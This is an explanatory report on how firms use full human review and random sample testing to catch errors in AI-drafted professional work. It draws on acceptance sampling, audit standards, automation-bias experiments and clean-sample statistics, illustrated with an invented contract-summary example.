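# Human review and random sample testing as quality controls for AI-generated professional work

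## What do human review and sample testing each do?

Firms mainly rely on human review and random sample testing to control the quality of professional work drafted by AI, such as legal filings, consulting reports, audit papers, translations and clinical notes. Both controls are much older than AI. In a full human review, a qualified person checks every piece of work before anyone uses it. In a sample test, a person checks a randomly chosen part of the work, and the firm judges the whole by the result.

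A full review removes errors from the work, while a sample test mainly measures how many errors there are, so a firm that replaces one with the other gets a different kind of protection.

In this report, an output is a single piece of AI-drafted work, such as a summary, filing, or note. A material error is a mistake that the client or the responsible professional would insist on correcting, such as a wrong termination date. A clumsy sentence usually doesn't count. The error rate is the share of outputs that contain a material error before any check. The detection rate is the share of those faulty outputs that a reviewer identifies. An escaped error is a material error that remains when someone uses the output.

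### An invented example

The example below is invented, and so are all of its numbers. They make the arithmetic easy to follow and describe no actual firm.

A firm produces 2,000 AI-drafted contract summaries a month. Sixty of them, or 3%, contain a material error. A reviewer needs 12 minutes to check one summary and finds 70% of the wrong ones. Each error that reaches the client leads to ten hours of extra work.

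If the firm reviews every summary, its reviewers find 42 of the 60 wrong ones and miss 18. If it checks a random sample of 60 summaries instead, the sample will contain 1.8 wrong ones on average, and the reviewers will miss some of those too.

| | Full review | Sample test of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 2,000 | 60 |
| Wrong summaries among those checked | 60 | 1.8 on average |
| Wrong summaries found and corrected | 42 | about 1.3 on average |
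| Escaped errors | 18 | about 58.7 on average |

The sample test is therefore nearly useless for correcting errors, but it lets the firm estimate how many of the 1,940 unread summaries are wrong. If the reviewer finds two wrong summaries among the 60, the firm can estimate that roughly 65 of the others are also wrong, with a wide margin either way, though it can't tell which ones.

Full review still lets 18 wrong summaries go out, even though a qualified person has checked every one. A slower check would presumably find more errors, but there is a limit to how much the firm can slow it down. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, argues that when a system writes a fluent analysis instead of producing a score, meaningful verification means repeating the work that the system was supposed to save. That is probably too strong for many errors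 in a contract summary, since a reviewer can look up a date faster than she can draft a page. It seems about right for omissions, because someone has to read the contract to be sure that the summary leaves out nothing important.

### Where the two controls come from

The practice of having a second person sign off on work has no inventor or founding date. A partner reads an associate's draft before it leaves the office, or a senior doctor countersigns a junior's note, and the person who signs takes on responsibility for the content. Auditing also began, at least in principle, as something close to full review. A legal judgment of 1885 made it the auditor's duty to verify every item before passing it, although Victorian auditors probably tested selectively more often than they admitted.

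Formal sampling began in telephone manufacturing. In the 1920s, Bell Telephone Laboratories worked on quality problems for Western Electric, which made the Bell System's equipment. Walter Shewhart, a physicist there, developed the control chart, which uses samples from the production line to control the manufacturing process. His colleagues Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked on how to decide whether to accept or reject a finished batch. The American Society for Quality's profile *Harold F. Dodge* credits Dodge with putting inspection on a scientific basis "in terms of controllable risks".

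Auditors were slow to adopt statistical sampling. According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey of the field, accountants knew by 1933 that a random sample could describe a large group of entries at low cost, but at first they seem to have used sampling only to check whether staff had followed procedures. In the late 1950s Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, began investigating wider uses. Errors in accounts are often rare, so a sample may well contain none. The usual formula for estimating the total error then gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the auditor knows the exact total. Stringer and Frederick Stephan of Princeton devised a method that still supports a reasonable inference from an error-free sample, and Stringer presented it to statisticians in 1963.

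Anyone who samples AI output faces the same difficulty. The survey cites 55 sets of accounts receivable with a median error rate of 2.4%, close to the 3% in the invented example. A random sample of 100 entries from a set with that rate would contain about two errors. Researchers had picked those sets because they contained many errors, so samples from ordinary ones may well contain even fewer.

### Judging a batch or changing the process

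A firm can use a sample result to accept or reject the batch the sample came from, or to decide whether the process that made the batch needs changing.

Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out how to use a sample to decide whether to accept a batch. The buyer sets a tolerance, the percentage of defective pieces above which a batch is unsatisfactory. The buyer also sets a "consumer's risk", the probability of accepting a batch exactly at that tolerance. The inspector draws a random sample and counts the defects. The batch passes if the count is no higher than a fixed acceptance number; otherwise, the inspector examines every remaining piece.

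In Dodge and Romig's worked example, each batch holds 1,000 pieces, of which 1% are normally defective, and the buyer tolerates a 10% chance of accepting a batch that is 5% defective. Many combinations of sample size and acceptance number would give that protection. Dodge and Romig choose the one that requires the least inspection, which is to check 130 pieces and accept the batch if no more than three are defective. Some batches of normal quality will fail by chance and need complete inspection, which brings the average to 164 pieces per batch. If quality drops, more batches fail and inspection rises automatically, so the producer has a reason to fix the cause.

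The invented firm could copy this by holding back a batch of summaries and testing a sample. It would release the batch if the sample contained few errors and read all the rest if it contained many. A batch that passes will still usually contain wrong summaries, which Dodge and Romig openly accepted. They called for 100% inspection where every piece must conform.

Two of Dodge and Romig's assumptions fit AI-drafted text less well than telephone parts. They wanted every piece in a batch to be made under essentially the same conditions. A month of contract summaries may break that rule if it mixes leases with loan agreements, or if the vendor updates the model halfway through. Dodge and Romig (1941) also assumed, in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, that the inspector never overlooks a defect. The reviewer in the invented example overlooks 30% of the wrong summaries.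 Her samples will on average show an error rate of 2.1% when the true rate is 3%, so bad batches will pass more easily than the plan was designed to allow.

Auditors call this second problem nonsampling risk. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), warns that an auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement in a document they have examined. Examining a larger sample, or even every item, does not reduce this risk.

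For the process decision, the kind of error matters at least as much as the count. Suppose the reviewer finds two wrong summaries in her sample, and both omit an automatic-renewal clause. Correcting those two barely changes the month's error total, but rewriting the system's instructions so that it always covers renewal terms might prevent the same mistake in dozens of later summaries. The PCAOB likewise expects auditors to consider the nature and cause of the misstatements they find, including whether someone misunderstood an instruction or was careless.

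In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), the statistician W. Edwards Deming gave the two decisions separate names. He called a study enumerative if it leads to action on the material studied, and analytic if it leads to action on the process that produced the material. To tell them apart, he suggested imagining a check of 100% of the material. This would fully answer an enumerative question, within the limits of the checking method, but not an analytic one, which concerns future output produced under different conditions.

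Even if the invented firm read all of October's summaries without error, it would not know how many will be wrong in November, because the contracts, the instructions or the model may have changed by then. Deming held that no statistical method can solve this problem and that only knowledge of the subject matter can. He quoted a letter in which a large airline promised that nine aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, and asked how past tests could cover every future condition. A firm that cites last quarter's clean sample as assurance about this quarter's work makes a similar promise, unless it can show that nothing relevant has changed.

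### Why sampling cannot protect a single document

Neither use of a sample helps much when a great deal depends on one document. Suppose one of the 2,000 summaries covers the main contract in a company takeover. A random sample of 60 has a 3% chance of including that summary. If the sample misses it, nobody checks it and any errors remain.

The partner in charge can use the firm's overall error rate to estimate how likely a summary is to be wrong, which may help her set a budget for corrections. But finding no errors in the 60 sampled summaries would not change the one the takeover client receives, and any improvement to the process would come too late because the system has already written it. Reviewing that summary, at the example's detection rate, cuts the chance that it goes out wrong from 3% to 0.9%. The partner can try to cut it further by allowing more than 12 minutes for the review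 or by asking a second person to read the summary.

Sampling methods have long allowed for exceptions when an error would be too serious to risk missing. Dodge and Romig noted that sampling may be unsuitable for characteristics vital to a product's working if complete inspection is feasible. The PCAOB requires auditors to examine individually any item for which accepting some sampling risk is not justified, such as one where a single misstatement could exceed the tolerable amount for the whole account. The auditor then samples only from the remaining items.

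For AI-drafted work, the equivalent is to review every high-stakes output and sample the rest. This depends on someone recognising the high-stakes outputs beforehand. That is easy with a takeover contract but harder with a routine-looking lease that has an unlimited indemnity in a schedule, especially if the summary people use to sort the documents is itself the faulty output.

### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

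Firms and regulators often describe human checking as "human in the loop", a phrase that covers at least three arrangements: a person reviews each output before release, reviews outputs after release, or supervises the system without reading each output.

Part of the confusion is historical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three lineages that have since merged. In aviation the human had to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning people supplied feedback that developers used for further training. Related terms have since multiplied, and *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the history of several. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as approaches to oversight.

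*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers the most usable way to distinguish these roles. It calls a person "in the loop" only if an output cannot take effect without their sign-off. If outputs go out by default and the person can step in, that person is "on the loop". Whether the review comes before release matters more than how much time has passed. A reviewer who reads Friday's batch before its release on Monday can still stop a bad output, whereas one who reads last week's logs can only influence later ones.

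*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a third position, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. This kind of supervision can handle large volumes, but it reveals harm to individuals late. The book therefore recommends combining the arrangements according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision above a certain value.

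At the invented firm, 18 of the 60 errors reach clients if reviewers sign off on the summaries before release. If the same reviewers read the same 2,000 summaries a week after delivery, they find the same 42 errors, but all 60 have already reached clients and the firm can only send corrections. If a manager watches system logs and complaint figures but reads no summaries, all 60 reach clients, and the firm probably learns only of those that a client notices.

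The firm could claim to have a "human in the loop" in all three cases. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to this use of the phrase because it implies safety without specifying what the person does or achieves. Their objection seems fair, though requiring sign-off before release does not guarantee safety either. A person who approves everything without reading it is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and as Mitchell and colleagues put it, "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". To know what protection the firm provides, a client would have to ask who reads which summaries, when they read them, and whether a summary can go out without their approval.

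## How does a person check AI output, and what gets missed?

A reviewer's approval is worth little unless she has compared the output with something outside it, such as the contract for a contract summary, the cases and evidence for a legal brief, or the underlying data for a consulting report. A careful reviewer checks whether each cited source exists, contains the quoted words, and supports the claim. She also recalculates the figures and looks for anything important the draft leaves out.

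### The steps of a careful check

One of the invented firm's summaries might contain the sentence "Either party may terminate on 30 days' notice (clause 14.2)". The reviewer starts by looking for clause 14.2. If the contract ends at clause 12, she has found an error in seconds, without needing any legal knowledge. If the clause is there, she compares the wording and may find that the notice period is 90 days.

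Judging whether the clause supports the sentence takes longer because she has to understand what she reads. Clause 14.2 may offer 30 days' notice only to the customer, or clause 22 may suspend the right for the first two years. The sentence then cites a real clause and repeats its words but is still wrong. Legal research tools make the same kind of mistake. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study with public defenders, one lawyer gives the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool may produce a sensible-sounding answer and cite a real decision, but "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says".

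To check a figure, the reviewer has to recalculate it from the numbers in the contract. If the rent starts at £100,000 a year and rises by 3% each year, the total over five years is about £531,000. A system that instead added 3% once to five years' rent at £100,000 would get £515,000, which looks reasonable. Auditors also use a rougher test, the analytical review, in which they compare a figure with what they would expect. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* argues that this would have exposed a US$200bn error by the accounting firm EY. It would miss the error in the rent total, which is only 3% too low.

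To check a statement in the summary, the reviewer looks it up in the contract. To find omissions, she has to start from the contract, decide which terms the client needs to know about, and look for each of them in the summary. If the contract has 40 pages and she has 12 minutes, she has at most 18 seconds a page. In practice she will look up the few clauses that usually matter and miss the unusual ones.

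Even checks that start from the draft can require many lookups. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a set of 1,300 short legal excerpts with deliberate citation errors. The language model GPT-5, set up to run its own searches, took an average of 15.3 steps to check each excerpt.

### Why omissions and misstatements are harder to find

A reviewer can catch an invented case by searching for it, but the search won't reveal that a real case has been misstated. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a paper on detecting legal errors by AI, points out that a model can have the right document and still distort the facts or misstate what a court decided, in prose that looks stylistically correct. The reviewer will notice only if she reads the decision and understands it well enough to recognize the error.

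A reviewer can also stop checking too soon. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* describes a brief whose cases were all real and whose citations were correct, but which relied on an attorney's declaration that did not exist. A reviewer who looked up only the cases would have approved it.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because nothing on the page prompts a doubt. People missed them before AI, too. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports on debt cases that a court had decided without a defence from the debtor. In four of them, the court's own review had not caught major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as missing documentary evidence. For AI summaries of depositions (a witness's sworn testimony before trial), *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes showing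 the reviewer which facts the summary omits and which of its claims lack support in the testimony.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of how detection varies with the type of error. In the experiment, 2,784 crowdworkers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", which the researchers had chosen themselves, and participants had to accept or reject it. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77% of those apparently copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that appeared in the right place but broke one of the rules for valid values.

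Participants could see the rules at the bottom of every screen, but they still had to apply them, whereas they could catch a wrong digit just by comparing two numbers. Professionals who know the rules would presumably do better than 31%, but it would be surprising if the order of the error types changed. A single detection rate, such as the 70% in the invented example, is therefore an average over errors that reviewers nearly always catch and errors they usually miss.

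What the public knows about AI errors is probably also skewed toward those that are easy to detect. Liu and colleagues counted over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. Anyone with access to a legal database, including the opponent and the judge, can identify a fabricated case. Real cases that lawyers have misdescribed would be much harder to count, so these errors may be more common than the published examples suggest.

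### Checking a draft and working independently

A reviewer who checks an AI draft starts from its answer and looks for reasons to reject it. She could instead write her own answer first and then compare the two. This makes omissions much easier to catch, because she will quickly notice when a term in her notes is missing from the AI's summary. But it takes about as long as writing the summary without AI, so most firms have people check drafts and accept that the draft will influence them.

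That influence also occurs when a person wrote the draft. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade a piece of student work that already carried a mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher also saw which of the student's five answers were right. One version had four right answers and a fair mark of 8, while the other had one right answer and a fair mark of 2. The researchers told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

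When the suggested mark was unfairly harsh, teachers who believed a colleague had given it ended up 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average, and those who believed an AI had given it ended up 1.6 points away. After statistical adjustment, the AI label made the gap 22% larger. When the suggested mark was unfairly generous, the label made no significant difference. No group graded the work without a suggested mark, so some of the 1.4 points may reflect how teachers grade anyway.

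Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having contrary information. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. A contract reviewer commits an error of commission if she approves "30 days" in an AI summary with the contract's 90-day clause open on her screen. She commits an error of omission if she never looks for a cap on liability because the summary doesn't mention one.

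Reviewers miss some errors through lack of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate their attention. A busy reviewer gives less attention to a source that is usually right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. If this also holds for documents, reviewers will rely on the draft most where checking takes the most work, such as checking for misstatements and omissions.

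### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Most experiments that gave professionals wrong AI advice were in medicine. An influential early one, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), predates the widespread use of language models in clinics. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

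Radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The least experienced rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misrated more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. The researchers had simulated the AI, however, and a tool that is wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust in real practice.

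A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested the same thing with a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

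The average over all six cases understates the effect, because three of the cases contained no planted error. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

The control group had correct advice on every case, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Neither this comparison nor the mammogram study shows that physicians with a faulty AI do worse than physicians with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an earlier simulated study of 223 health professionals, does support that conclusion. It reports that correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

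People may adopt AI output less readily in real practice than in these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which researchers checked whether physicians had simply adopted a chatbot's material. They trained a classifier to tell these physicians' clinical notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and it did barely better than chance. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. The physicians evidently didn't copy the AI wholesale, but the results would look the same if they had ignored it.

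There is much less evidence on lawyers and auditors. The published legal experiments mostly test whether AI helps law students work faster or better, not whether practising lawyers notice a misstated case. For auditors, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* They predict that automating part of an audit will make auditors less motivated and worsen their judgment afterwards, but the proposal contains no results.

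### Where reviewers add value

Studies that plant errors measure how people cope with bad advice, but not how much they gain from good advice. Meta-analyses of human-AI work cover both. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, notes that the three researchers found no such loss when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023. Most of the 106 experiments tested older, non-generative AI.

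*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a successor to the same researchers' earlier analysis, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allow this second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The exact figures deserve some caution because AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

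The negative figure compares the combination with whichever of the two, human or AI, did better in each experiment. Because that was sometimes the human, the figure doesn't measure how much worse an AI's work gets when a person is involved, and it doesn't show that a firm would do better to release AI drafts unread. For a firm that has already decided to use AI drafts, the relevant comparison is between reviewed and unreviewed drafts. The 2024 analysis is more useful here because it found that the combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but that people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

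Reviewers probably add most when they know something the system doesn't, or can look it up. This is often true in contract review, where the reviewer has the contract open and can check a doubtful date. It is less often true of a difficult diagnosis. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians, and those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access, so those with access mostly failed to benefit from the better answers available to them.

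Reviewers also sometimes introduce errors by changing text that was correct. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, one AI figure looked wrong but was right, and only 21% of the participants accepted it. The arithmetic in the invented example assumes that reviewers never introduce errors.

### When errors become rare

Reviewers may become less careful as the AI gets better and its errors become rarer. The classic evidence is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), in which people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

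People stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. They may also want stronger evidence before they report a find, because they have learned that most things that look suspicious turn out to be harmless. Both habits are reasonable in a way. A contract reviewer who expects the next summary to be correct will be right 97 times out of 100, and reading faster will seem to do no harm.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters with higher-quality AI read job applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI the researcher had deliberately made imperfect. Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that patent examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted, and that they then search less and grant more patents, which are on average less valid. A firm that gives reviewers less time because its model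 has improved could see both effects.

If a new model cuts the invented firm's wrong summaries from 60 a month to 20 and reviewers still find 70% of them, six errors reach clients each month, compared with 18 now. If reviewers find only 50%, ten do. Detection would have to fall to 10% before as many errors reached clients as now. A better model therefore usually leaves clients better off, though by less than the firm expects, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters show that exceptions are possible.

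The firm's reviewers used to report 42 errors a month and now report 10. A manager who sees only the reports can't tell how much of the drop comes from better drafts and how much from less careful reading.

The miss rates from image search don't transfer directly to documents. A person searching an image has everything in view and decides only when to stop, while someone checking a summary of a contract must also decide whether to open the contract, which gives her another chance to stop early. But if she has to record the page number of each of eight key terms, she can't finish without looking them up, and what she expects to find matters less. Reviewers probably miss more errors in documents too when errors are rare, but an experiment with images doesn't justify assuming a 30% miss rate.

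There is little direct evidence on text. In the closest test, Beck and colleagues made the first three AI figures either all correct or all wrong to see whether early experience would change how people treated the other seven. It made no meaningful difference. But four of those seven were wrong, so errors were never rare, and ten tables may be too few for anyone to become complacent.

Some professionals also handle rare errors well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%, and the researchers counted 12 in which a pathologist made a diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's mistake. That is one for every ten AI errors, a far better record than the radiologists had with mammograms. The pathologists may have been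 unusually attentive because they knew researchers were watching, and the trial did not compare this AI with a less accurate one.

### Forming a view before seeing the draft

Having a reviewer commit to an answer before she sees the AI's draft might keep the draft from swaying her. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders in a randomised trial with clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises the trial, clinicians who used the AI did better than those with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Neither order reliably beat the AI alone. The order seems to matter less than one might hope, but the trial measured diagnostic performance in general, and catching a wrong recommendation may be a different skill.

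In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians revise their answers after seeing an AI's. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times.

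Forming a view first did not fully protect them, since they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of those cases. No group saw the AI answer first, so we cannot tell how much worse they would have done that way. Law students had a similar problem with their own writing. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study of about 100 students who used AI in the last stage to revise a legal memo. Weak memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse after students incorporated the AI's revisions.

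If the reviewer at the invented firm wrote a full summary of every contract herself, there would be little point in using AI. She could instead spend three or four minutes with the contract, noting the dates, the sums and any unusual clause, before opening the AI summary. This would help most with omissions, because she would have her own short list to compare with the summary. The idea is sensible, but none of these trials tested it on documents.

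### Links to sources

Many AI tools now link each statement to its source passage, so a reviewer can check more quickly whether the source exists and what it contains. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues found that AI highlighting in the text of legal complaints cut the time 206 law students needed for a task by 30%.

The reviewer still has to judge whether the passage supports the statement, and links can mislead. They were generally a good sign in Chanda and colleagues' study, where the AI was right on 93% of the questions for which most physicians thought a source supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if one did.

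Those numbers are small, and the physicians judged which sources gave support, so the misleading cases may have been the harder questions. But the danger is plausible, because a link to a real clause makes a misreading of that clause look more trustworthy. Links also don't reveal omissions, since a clause that the summary leaves out has no sentence to attach a link to.

Explanations of how the AI reached its answer have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that, in the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no difference to whether a human and an AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. In its 2026 successor, people gained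 more from AI when it provided explanations. The researchers regard that result as exploratory, and people could gain more on average but still make worse decisions when the explanation is wrong.

### Checklists and a second reader

Software engineers have used checklists for review since the 1970s. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections in 1976. Small teams with fixed roles went through the code with written checklists, recorded every defect, and could not pass the work on until someone had verified the corrections. Fagan reported that inspections found most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%. That figure is for the whole procedure, which also took trained moderators and a good deal of time, so it doesn't show how much the checklists contributed.

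A checklist should still help, particularly with omissions. If it lists a liability cap, a renewal clause and a change-of-control clause, the reviewer will look for each one and doesn't have to notice unprompted that one is missing. The checklist won't help with a term that nobody thought to put on it. Prompts may also draw attention to the wrong things. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which programmers with AI help found more minor problems in code but no additional serious ones.

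Adding a second reader could bring a larger gain, but readers tend to miss the same errors. If each reader found 70% of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 91%, and the invented firm would miss about 5 errors instead of 18. Suppose instead that 40 of the 60 wrong summaries contain an easy error, which any reader finds 90% of the time, and 20 contain a hard one, which any reader finds 30% of the time. One reader still finds 42 in total.

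| Type of error | Wrong summaries | Escape one reader | Escape two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90% found) | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Hard (30% found) | 20 | 14 | 9.8 |
| Total | 60 | 18 | 10.2 |

About 10 errors now get past both readers, roughly twice as many as the simple calculation gives, and nearly all of them are hard ones. A second reader is therefore more useful doing a different check from the first. The firm might have the first reader compare the summary with the contract while the second reads the contract and lists its unusual terms.

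The second reader should also work without seeing the first reader's conclusions. The Greek teachers gave marks close to a wrong one even when they thought a colleague had given it, so a reviewer will probably read a summary less critically if it has a colleague's initials on it. Research on software inspection also supports independent review. Kamalı and colleagues describe a study by Votta that found reviewers discover most defects while preparing alone, before the inspection meeting. Johnson and Tjahjono later found no significant difference in detection between inspections with a meeting and those without.

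### Planted errors

A firm can also insert known errors into some drafts and see whether its reviewers find them. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons into the scans of ordinary bags. Inserting errors makes them less rare, which should keep reviewers alert. It also lets the firm measure the detection rate, which it can't learn from reviewers' error reports alone.

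If the invented firm planted errors in 100 of its correct summaries each month, the share with an error would rise from 3% to 8%. It is not known whether that would be enough to change how people read. It is encouraging that Dell'Acqua's recruiters did better with an imperfect AI. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own habit of verification at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had never met one, but this may be because careful students notice more fabrications. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, three wrong answers in a row did not help the participants.

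The case for planting errors to measure detection is stronger. If a reviewer finds 35 of 50 planted errors, her detection rate is about 70%, plus or minus roughly 12 percentage points. But a firm that plants wrong dates and invented clauses will overestimate detection, because reviewers find these most easily. It needs to plant omissions and subtle misreadings in realistic proportions, and to remove every planted error before a client sees the summary.

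### Training, prompts and the choice of reviewer

Training alone isn't enough. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. Since all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Knowledge of the subject may protect people more than knowledge of AI. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 residents in breast imaging, those further along in training were also much less susceptible.

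*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 93% of participants who received a warning later said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who received no warning. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had been wrong.

Beck and colleagues' findings suggest that a reviewer's attitude to AI and the work a correction creates also affect how many errors get caught. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and were more accurate overall. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. When participants had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, missing more errors but also challenging fewer correct figures. The firm could therefore let its reviewers flag a doubtful sentence for someone else to fix.

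The most direct test of a remedy is a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for the reliability of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reliability scores came from three other language models, so these physicians had both a reminder to be careful and a second opinion from AI, and the trial did not test the two separately.

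## How large a sample is needed, and what does it show?

If a firm checks 59 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the batch is wrong. To lower that limit to 1%, it has to check 299 and find no errors. Both numbers assume that the reviewer notices every error. Reviewers miss some, so the firm needs a larger sample.

### The clean-sample formula

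Suppose that a share p of all outputs is wrong. One randomly chosen output is then correct with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. Setting that probability at 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit, which is the highest error rate still compatible with the sample at 95% confidence:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

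If a sample of 60 summaries contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 4.9%. If 4.9% of all the summaries were wrong, only one such sample in twenty would contain no errors.

If a sample of n cases contains no adverse events, the 95% upper limit on their rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* If a surgeon has performed 60 operations without a certain complication, the risk of that complication could still be as high as 5%. Lawyers can use the same arithmetic to estimate how many relevant documents a search has missed in litigation.

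A sample with errors in it also has an upper limit, namely the error rate at which a sample would contain so few errors only 5% of the time. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces the values from a guide by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Some of them are:

| Sample size | No errors | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
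| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 12.5% |
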